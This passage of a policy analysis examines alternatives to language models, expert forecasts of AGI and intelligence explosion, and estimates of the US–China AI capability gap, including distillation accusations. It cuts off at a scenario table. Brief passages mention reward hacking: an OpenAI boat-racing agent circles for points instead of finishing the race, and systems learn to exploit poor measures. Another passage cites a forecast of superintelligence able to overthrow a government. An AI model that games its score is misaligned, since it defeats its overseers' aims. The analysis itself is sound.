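An agent with a good predictive model f can try out many actions in simulation and carry out only the best one, which saves much trial and error. The best-known design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), proposed by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. One network turns what the system has observed, such as part of a video, into a list of numbers that keeps the gist. Another network does the same for a part the system hasn't observed. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the actual list. Because the system never has to reproduce every pixel, it can ignore fluttering leaves and track a passing car.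 Designers must rule out a useless solution in which the networks turn every scene into the same list, making the predictions trivially perfect.

A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command that it had not seen before, which is a real result on a modest task. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion with no plans for revenue. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion.

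Other world models generate pictures. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a photorealistic place that an AI agent can explore, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. World Labs has pointed out that such systems, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey has raised $310 million, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Reaching something like GPT-3 will take far more data. The most useful kind, first-person video of ordinary chores, is so scarce that start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

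It isn't settled whether language models lack world models. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, researchers trained models to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, but the map inside those models contained nonsensical routes and impossible physics. Such a model can work well until a road closes, which may partly explain why agents do better on well-specified tasks than on messy ones.

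*Reinforcement learning from experience* goes further than the reinforcement learning in today's models, which refines what a model has already learned from human text. David Silver, who led this research at DeepMind until 2026, wants a system to learn from its own trials with no human examples at all. A classic method, temporal difference learning, shows how it can work. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from each situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

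V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is any reward received on that step, s′ is the new situation, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. For example, suppose a chess program gives itself a 60% chance of winning, and one move later it sees that the chance is 70%. With no reward yet, no discounting and α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 61%. After millions of games, the estimates become good enough to play by.

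Silver's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without studying any human games. His start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April and has no product yet. Most activities lack the clear winner that a chess game usually has, and a poorly chosen score can lead a system badly astray. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised models that learn from human writing, and so pick up something close to ordinary human values, before systems that learn by pursuing a score. An official who funds this path as a hedge against slow progress should count this risk as a drawback.

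*Neurosymbolic* systems combine a language model with explicit concepts and rules that a program can manipulate step by step. Yuan Cao, also formerly of DeepMind, argues that a trained language model can only recombine what it has stored, because its weights no longer change, and that people have new ideas by revising a web of concepts as they go. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March. Its main demonstration is a strong, flexible, light 3D-printed sheet with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got something similar. Their test wasn't rigorous, but it suggests the demonstration didn't need the new method. Neurosymbolic systems also overlap with the current path, since language models already use code interpreters and proof checkers, which are symbolic programs.

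Researchers in *brain-inspired* AI try to copy the brain's ability to learn from little data on very little power. Some designs use chips whose artificial neurons stay idle until a signal arrives and whose memory sits next to the arithmetic circuits, so that moving data takes less energy. *Embodied* AI puts the learning system in a robot, where it learns from the physical effects of its actions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that China backs both approaches alongside large language models. Neither has produced a general system that competes with a language model. Negele and colleagues noted in late 2025 that impressive robot demonstrations often relied on a human controlling the robot remotely.

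The companies named here have raised a little over $3.3 billion, about half of one percent of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026, mostly on the current path. So the alternatives' limited results are weak evidence that they can't work. The results are better evidence that the alternatives are unlikely to overtake language models before 2030, because a method at the stage of GPT-2 would have to improve very fast to do so.

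### What the experts expect

Leading researchers have given odds or dates, but for different events.

| Who | What they expect | Odds or date |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation | About 50% that one or two big ideas are still missing |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | The "age of scaling" ended around 2025 and an age of research has begun | None given |
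| Yann LeCun | Scaling language models won't be enough for human-level AI | None given |
| Patel | AI automates AI research, then matches or beats the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | AI research probably won't feed on itself strongly enough for an explosion | 10–20% for an explosion within three years; median of 2040 for full automation |
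| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI research becomes fully automatic, then accelerates | Over 50% for an explosion within a few years |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |
| Negele and colleagues | AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030 to 2040, or earlier |

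Christiano's figure comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Erdil's and Kokotajlo's figures come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

LeCun's and Patel's statements are compatible. Patel agrees that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't replace a video editor. But Patel claims that these models will soon be good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing. If so, the need for Hassabis's one or two big ideas might delay superintelligence by only a few months. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can soon automate AI research, and LeCun's and Sutskever's remarks have little bearing on that.

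There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the increase. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest bills at $23,000 a day. In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

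That division of labour matters more than it might seem. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s).

If agents do half the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would at most double the pace unless they took over some of the other half. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that agents rarely did high-level planning, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. Research won't speed up greatly until agents improve at the skills they are weakest in.

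Patel thinks AI systems will make advances in AI research, because it resembles the kind of mathematics they are good at. A lab can use a training recipe once measurements show that it works, even without a deep theory of why. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, but according to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, someone could have built it two years earlier from existing ideas. AI agents that run continuously and connect ideas from neighbouring fields might find many such inventions.

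Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that choosing the measurement is the hard part, because a system trained against a poor one will learn to exploit its flaws. Patel suggests several that would be hard to exploit, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. These are good tests of a finished system but less useful for guiding daily research, because testing an idea about training may take a large and expensive run, whereas a computer can check a proof with little computing. Patel's comparison of data and designs used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000, to answer one question.

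Erdil's doubts start from there. In the explosion that Kokotajlo expects, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a more or less fixed stock of real data, and each improvement helps produce the next, through many tenfold gains. If each round of improvement is a fraction r as large as the one before, and r is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − r) times the first round. That is twice the first round if r is 0.5 and ten times if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else runs out. METR's finding shows that the first round was substantial but is very weak evidence about r. On the present evidence Erdil's caution seems reasonable, and so does Kokotajlo's alarm, since nobody can rule out a high value. The two men agreed that their probabilities were too close to change how seriously governments should plan.

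### Why the paths tend to succeed or fail together

Pursuing several technical paths protects a country less than the number of paths suggests, because most of the alternatives train neural networks on the same chips as language models and must compete for them. Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. A war over Taiwan or a credit crisis would set back work on world models as well as language models. Chips designed to work like the brain are a partial exception, if someone can manufacture them.

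An alternative to language models is a weaker hedge if the same shock could stop both. Suppose language models have a 60% chance of reaching some goal and an alternative has a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the alternative still has a 30% chance when language models fail. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a shock that stops both, and that without the shock their chances are independent, at 75% and 37.5%. The overall odds are still 60% and 30%, but the shock now accounts for half of the cases in which language models fail. Across all the cases in which they fail, which are the ones where the hedge is needed, the alternative works only about 19% of the time, a drop of more than a third.

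The same companies are also pursuing several technical paths at once. Google DeepMind builds Genie 3 as well as language models, and Meta hired away the head of the Genie 3 effort to do similar work. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. If one of these methods succeeds, there is a good chance an existing leader will already have it or will be able to buy the compute to scale it up faster than its inventors can.

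Language models may also find their own successor. Marblestone says that scaling might not solve learning on the job, but a scaled-up model could invent a solution "because it's a researcher". Marblestone doubts that this will happen soon, because the step lies too far outside what today's models know. Others are betting on automated researchers within a year or two. If they are right, the American bet on language models could still succeed even if LeCun is correct about them. Governments deciding how much public money the alternatives deserve shouldn't assume that the alternatives are independent of language models.

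### Writing down a range

Officials can use the method of Negele and colleagues, who collect existing forecasts to get an outside view and then ask whether compute, data or algorithms would be a serious enough obstacle to make early dates implausible. Collecting forecasts guards against relying too much on one's own reasoning, and checking for obstacles guards against copying forecasters who have all been reading one another.

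Forecasts need such a check because they can change quickly. Between February and April 2025, the consensus date for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from March 2030 to November 2032. Within a few months in 2026, Patel's estimate moved earlier by at least as much. Small differences in wording also matter. In summarizing the debate, Patel put Erdil's estimate at about a 20% chance of an explosion "before 2029", but Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years, which run to late 2029. An average of such numbers, with or without Hassabis's 50%, would have no clear meaning.

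So the official should write down an event, a date and any conditions before assigning a probability. A modest forecast might be that by the end of 2029, AI agents will complete, unaided, at least 80% of the well-specified research tasks that would take a person most of a working day. At OpenAI, the success rate on such tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, so the odds of success grew about 3.6-fold. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the success rate would pass 80% before the end of 2027. Progress may slow on the tasks where agents are weakest, and researchers will probably give agents harder work as they improve. Even so, a probability of 80–95% seems fair.

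Superintelligence needs a longer chain of steps, which can be estimated separately. For automated research to produce AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field by the end of 2029, assuming no government slows the work down, three things have to happen. AI has to take over nearly all AI research in time (perhaps 40–85% likely). Research then has to speed up greatly, the step Erdil doubts (again 40–85%). The gains also have to spread from checkable work to judgment, physical tasks and all other work (60–90%). Multiplying the low figures gives about 10%, and multiplying the high ones gives about 65%. The inputs are judgments, not measurements, but each has a reason behind it, and a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. Erdil's estimate falls near the bottom of the range and Kokotajlo's toward the top.

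Officials can use even a range this wide. If a policy looks right at both 10% and 65%, they can adopt it without waiting for Erdil and Kokotajlo to agree.

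## Estimating what China can do and what it is aiming for

If today's technical path leads to superintelligence, a US official will want to know how soon China could get there and whether it is trying to. In 2026, published estimates put Chinese models anywhere from two or three months to nine months behind American ones, and a Chinese state newspaper put them 3% behind. Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different things.

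### How a gap in months is calculated

The first step is to put every model on one scale. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and assumes that the chance of a model solving a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results.

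In the spring of 2026, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, at 800. Every 400 points on that scale multiply the odds of success by about ten, so on a task where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

The second step is to measure the gap in time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two measures. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to reach today's American level. Headlines usually give the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one is a forecast.

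Models also arrive in jumps, so there is seldom an old American model with exactly the right score. An analyst can count from the American model just below the Chinese one, which makes the gap look longer, or from the one just above, which makes it look shorter. The alternative is to draw a smooth line through the American scores and use its slope:

gap in months ≈ 12 × gap in points ÷ points the US frontier gains in a year.

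The frontier has gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since September 2024. A think tank report, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives index scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, both from the summer of 2026. At that rate, the 5-point gap equals a little over four months of progress.

Five points is also about 3% of 163, so "3% behind" and "four months behind" can describe the same gap. The percentage sounds much smaller, but it has no fixed meaning because the zero on such an index is arbitrary. If Epoch added 100 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 2% without any change in the models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. Caixin Global (2026) had already reported 2.7% in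 April, from Stanford's AI Index, while ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took figures of 9% for May and 6% for June from Bloomberg Intelligence. Combining these figures into one trend would suggest that China fell far behind between April and May and then recovered, which is very unlikely.

Measuring the gap in months is also imprecise, because two reasonable methods can differ by three months even when everyone accepts the tests. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been on average four months, or 8 points, behind the closed frontier since January. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should be about seven months. The frontier may have been rising faster than usual in early 2026, or matching individual models may give shorter gaps than a long trend line does.

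### Why the choice of tests matters so much

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, its V4 model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both results can be right, because V4's performance depended on the kind of test. It did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions and tying on a Princeton mathematics contest. It did much worse on tests whose questions aren't public, scoring 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 78% on rewriting software in a different programming language.

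A lab can train for a public test on purpose, or by accident because the questions have spread across the web, and this probably explains part of the difference. CAISI is part of a government that would like to see an American lead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. A stronger objection to its results is that CAISI ran every model with the same simple agent software and a fixed budget, and DeepSeek V4 might do better with software designed for it.

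Kimi K3 caused a bigger argument. When Moonshot announced it on July 16, it was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion weights, and it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a public comparison of web-page coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US officials had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them, but Fable 5 on only 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tests were about images or agents, and none covered hacking or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

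In a single week, people could honestly describe Chinese AI as one month or 11 months behind, depending on the measure they used. On the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scaling01 put K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index, which accounts for how hard each test is, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap was longer. If the existing trend continued, a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was released.

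Averages also hide performance on the hardest tasks, which matter a lot for security. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

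But a low average is not very reassuring, because K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported an earlier finding by the British institute that open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months before on hacking tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the institute made the measurements.

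In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its tests, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The new index gives more weight to long scientific and programming tasks, and 60% of it is now based on private questions or answers. The gap grew most on research tasks. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models all drop out of the top ten: has the US–China AI gap widened again?") reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on these tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

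According to Huxiu, the gap between the best American and Chinese models had grown to 18 points by December 8, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. This was a real change, since the tests stayed the same. The top American score had risen from 58 to 65 in about six weeks, while the top Chinese score had risen from 46 to 47. At that American pace, 18 points is about three and a half months of progress, which roughly matches Raschka's estimate from the same month that the best Chinese open-weight model was only three months behind. When the frontier speeds up, a follower can fall further behind in ability while the gap in months hardly changes.

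Huxiu also reports that Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage. A low price per token doesn't help if a model needs many more tokens to finish a task. On Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task and scored 57, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42. Other Chinese models are cheaper, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

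All these figures cover released models. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 thinks the figures understate the American labs' lead by about a month because those labs spend longer on safety testing. The gap could be smaller than that, since nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how long they hold their models back.

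| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models from 2023 to December 2025 | Best US and Chinese models on Epoch's index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro on tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro on public and private tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's old index | 1.2–1.6 months, or 2.9 from trend lines |
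| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months, or 6.1 from trend lines |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top models of each country | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Closed and open-weight models on the new index | 12 points |
| Huxiu, December 2026 | Best US and Chinese models on the new index | 18 points |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model and the US frontier | About 3 months |

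The nine-month figure comes from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), which said in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. It is best read as a warning about how wide the gap could become.

In December 2026, released Chinese models seem to trail American ones by three to nine months. The gap is closer to three months for everyday coding and office work, and closer to nine for unfamiliar problems and the hardest tasks. Estimates also depend on when they are made, because the gap tends to narrow when a Chinese lab releases a model and widen when American labs respond. SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's chart puts the gap at about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 points that November. An official who reacts to a single release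 will therefore usually be reacting to the gap near its narrowest or widest.

### Similar models, very different numbers of chips

Even an accurate comparison of the best models reveals little about how many copies of them each country can run. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* warned that closely matched models would hide a large American lead in total compute. It also predicted that China would match American models that year, which overestimated China's progress.

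The US lead in compute looks larger in individual data centers than in national totals. The United States has about seven times China's compute, but Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, or roughly one-fourteenth. Comparing two sites can mislead because a lab can spread its work over several sites or rent computing abroad, but very large training runs are easier on one big cluster.

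The difference between individual labs is even greater. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much compute as ByteDance's main AI team has and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. These are second-hand estimates of numbers that companies keep secret, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that the American labs have far more compute.

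Some Chinese developers are pessimistic about catching up. TheWhiteBox quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, as telling a conference in Beijing that "the gap is actually widening". The head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Chinese developers a 20% chance or less of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Developers who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but companies don't usually tell their customers that they expect to lose, so the pessimism may be sincere.

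### How much of China's capability is home-grown

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December essay on the forum LessWrong, divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning staff, and the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models at work. They think an official should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and the answer depends on the split.

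A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the United States leads China by 5 points on Epoch's index and each country gains 14 points a year. Let h be the share of China's gains that it could make without American models or chips.

| Home-grown share, h | If the US stops advancing, China catches up in | If the US keeps advancing and cuts off the rest, the gap after a year is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 5 points, or 4 months |
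| 50% | 9 months | 12 points, or 10 months |
| 25% | 17 months | 15.5 points, or 13 months |

The gap today is the same in every row, but the outcomes differ widely. If China's progress is nearly all its own, the United States would soon lose its lead if it paused, and stopping distillation would achieve almost nothing. If most of China's progress comes from the United States, the lead is much safer than it looks. The calculation exaggerates these differences a little, because Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models during a pause, and would probably replace some of what they had lost after a cut-off.

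Some people argue both that Chinese labs keep up by copying American models and that China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down. The essay mtslive, in *America First*, points out that these claims are in tension. Both can be true only if enough of China's progress comes from its own work to carry it past the frontier once there is nothing new to copy.

The best-known evidence for a large derived share is the set of distillation accusations that SCSP collected in October. By Anthropic's count, four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to hold at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million of these to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic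 to the new model within a day. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) see other causes for the narrowing gap as well.

These numbers show that Chinese companies went to great trouble to get Claude's answers, but they don't measure how much the answers helped. SCSP says that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that benchmark scores can't separate China's own advances from gains due to distillation. The counts also don't track the quality of the models. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges but made the best Chinese model of the spring, and Moonshot made the best one of the summer with about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba. But Anthropic can only count what it detects on its own service, so a company with a low count may have been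 better at hiding its activity or may have copied from someone else.

The volume is small for training data. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges come to about 144 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the roughly 36 trillion used to train its mid-2025 model. But a lab would use the exchanges after the first stage of training, when a small amount of excellent data can make a large difference.

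In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that even this gives a model only a start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning. Labs distil because it is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and China has plenty of experts who could write them. Beren works at Zyphra, an American lab that also distils from other models, so he writes from first-hand knowledge but is also defending his company's practice.

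K3's poor hacking results could reflect either distillation from American models or a shortage of chips. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and according to The Decoder, K3's weakness at writing exploits fits the accusation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a copier would find few examples to learn from. But a lab with too few chips for long reinforcement learning would probably have the same weakness. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* argues that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's performance but doesn't come close to fully explaining it. K3 was about as good as expected for its size, and Moonshot can't easily double the size again.

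Work that outsiders can inspect provides better evidence of home-grown skill. Chan describes how Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to work with weights stored in four bits each, which makes it much cheaper to run. American labs do similar research, but Chinese labs put more of their effort into it because they have to. Epoch estimates that K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a sixteenth as many as GPT-5, and it scored 5 points lower. Some of that efficiency may have come from distillation, because learning from good answers takes less compute than discovering them.

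Most of the people making these arguments have an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic, which supplied the counts, competes with the labs it accuses. SCSP grew out of Schmidt's commission on AI and exists to promote American technological strength. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American labs to slow down, a position that is easier to defend if Chinese progress depends on American progress. They describe the influence of distillation only as "plausibly significant".

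According to Huxiu, American labs had begun to block distillation and encrypt some outputs by the autumn of 2026, and the gap then grew by 6 points in six weeks. This is only weak evidence that Chinese labs depend on American models, because nearly all of the change came from new American releases, and six weeks is too short for a loss of training data to show up in finished models. The change in the gap over a year of effective blocking would be much better evidence.

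Until then, an official might assume that China could make 40% to 80% of its recent progress unaided. The low figure applies if China has relied heavily on smuggled or foreign chips and on distillation, and the high one applies if Beren's argument is entirely right. Given the 5-point gap, China would need roughly five to eleven months to catch up if the United States stopped. The United States would therefore lose its lead during a one-year pause on almost any assumption in this range, but not during a three-month pause.

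### What Beijing's plans give priority to

A country that is able to race for the most advanced AI may not want to. China's official plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI+" guideline of August 2025 calls for using AI in six broad areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target is for more than 70% of the economy and society to be using AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The guideline sets no date for AGI and no target for the size or ability of the best model.

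The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, have a similar emphasis. They call for advances in AI theory and a better supply of compute, algorithms and data, but they tell the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. They reserve "extraordinary measures" for a list of technologies in which China depends on foreigners, including chips, machine tools and basic software. They list embodied AI as an industry of the future, along with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain–computer interfaces.

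The plans don't rule out a race, however. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't buy the chips for it would also start by building a chip industry, and would have good reason not to announce the goal. The party has shown some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Readers tend to choose the translation that fits what they already expect, whether that is a race or a focus on industry.

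### What Chinese companies say and do

Some company leaders state their aims much more plainly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the aim was superintelligence.

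Spending is better evidence of a company's aims than talk of superintelligence, which is easy and attracts engineers and investors in China as it does in California. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The four largest American spenders planned an average of more than $160 billion each for 2026. Alibaba's commitment is large for a Chinese company, but much of it pays for data centers that serve ordinary customers.

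Moonshot's behaviour is more telling, because it shows that at least one Chinese lab is pursuing the frontier as fast as its chips allow. A company that cared only about cheap applications would probably not have built K3, which is slow and, by Chinese standards, expensive. Fortune (2026) puts its price at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4. Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May and had annual revenue of little more than $200 million, yet it trained the largest open-weight model in the world.

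The Chinese state isn't necessarily trying to reach AGI first. A government set on that goal would probably pool the country's scarce chips in one or two projects and keep the results secret. By the estimates Huxiu cites, DeepSeek has only about a seventh of the compute of ByteDance's main AI team, and several other labs compete for the rest. The labs also publish the weights of many of their best models, so American companies can use them for free. Cursor, an American coding company, used an earlier Kimi model to help build its own agent. Publishing weights is a sensible way to win users around the world, but it makes very little sense for a country that hopes to keep a decisive capability to itself.

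### Evidence that China is betting on other paths

Another possibility is that China is aiming for AGI by a different route. Two 2025 studies from Georgetown's CSET make the best case for this. The first, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, draws on leading Chinese scientists' public statements and research, and on government announcements. Many of these scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to general intelligence. According to CSET, the Chinese state backs both language models and their alternatives, and funds research on building values into AI systems. CSET warns that Western developers could quickly fall behind if their bet on language models fails.

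One prominent critic is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to head a general AI institute in Beijing. Zhu compares language models to parrots, which repeat what they have heard, and wants machines more like crows, which can work out a new problem from very little experience. LeCun and other Western researchers make similar criticisms. The difference, if CSET is right, is that the Chinese government supports work on alternatives as part of a plan.

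The second study, *Wuhan's AI Development*, uses public Chinese-language sources to examine one city. It describes a programme in which a branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an institute linked to Peking University, and Huawei put AI into factories, commerce and city administration. CSET uses "embodied" here to cover more than robots. The AI would become more general by learning from the data the city produces as it runs. Wuhan would then serve as a model for the rest of the country. The same systems would help the state supervise its citizens.

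The two studies are good evidence that Chinese scientists and officials take alternatives to language models seriously, but weaker evidence about funding or results. Scientists who call language models a dead end often run institutes that would receive the funds for an alternative. Chinese cities compete for Beijing's approval by announcing ambitious programmes, and a plan to learn from a whole city's data doesn't prove that the method works. Neither study shows that spending on these alternatives comes close to what Chinese companies spend on language models. The Chinese systems that alarmed Washington in 2025 and 2026, from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3, were all language models.

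The Wuhan programme also makes it hard to separate racing to AGI from using AI, since CSET thinks the programme is meant to reach AGI through widespread use. If that worked, an American official who dismissed a Chinese factory programme as mere application would have missed its most important purpose. So far there is no sign that this approach works better than training on text and checkable problems.

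### How to combine the evidence

CNAS considers four interpretations of China's pursuit of AGI and concludes that the best description may be a messy, still-developing mix of all four. This mix fits the evidence better than any single interpretation. "China" here includes party leaders who want growth and control, ministries that want Chinese chips, cities that want investment, scientists with their own theories, and founders who want to beat OpenAI.

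Beijing is most likely (perhaps 65–80%) giving priority to using AI and making its own chips, while letting several companies race for the frontier and keeping some money in other technical paths. There is a further 10–20% chance that it has already decided to reach AGI first and is limited mainly by its chips. The remaining possibility is that the leadership has no real interest in AGI and regards Chinese AI founders' talk of it as marketing. China's plans and the scattering of its chips make the first possibility more likely than the second, but the chip shortage makes it hard to be sure.

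These odds could also go out of date much faster than the capability estimates. China would need years to build enough chip factories and data centers to match the United States, but it could order ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot to pool their existing chips in a matter of weeks. ByteDance's main team alone has about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI, so the combined project would be a serious competitor from the start.

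## Testing each policy against several possible futures

The odds of superintelligence by the end of 2029 are somewhere between 10% and 65%, so an official can't base a policy on a single forecast. Sullivan and Feldman propose working with several futures at once. They ask three questions, about superintelligence, copying and China's aims, and each has two possible answers. That gives eight possible worlds, each of which requires a different American policy.

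| World | AI progress | Catching up | Is China racing? | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
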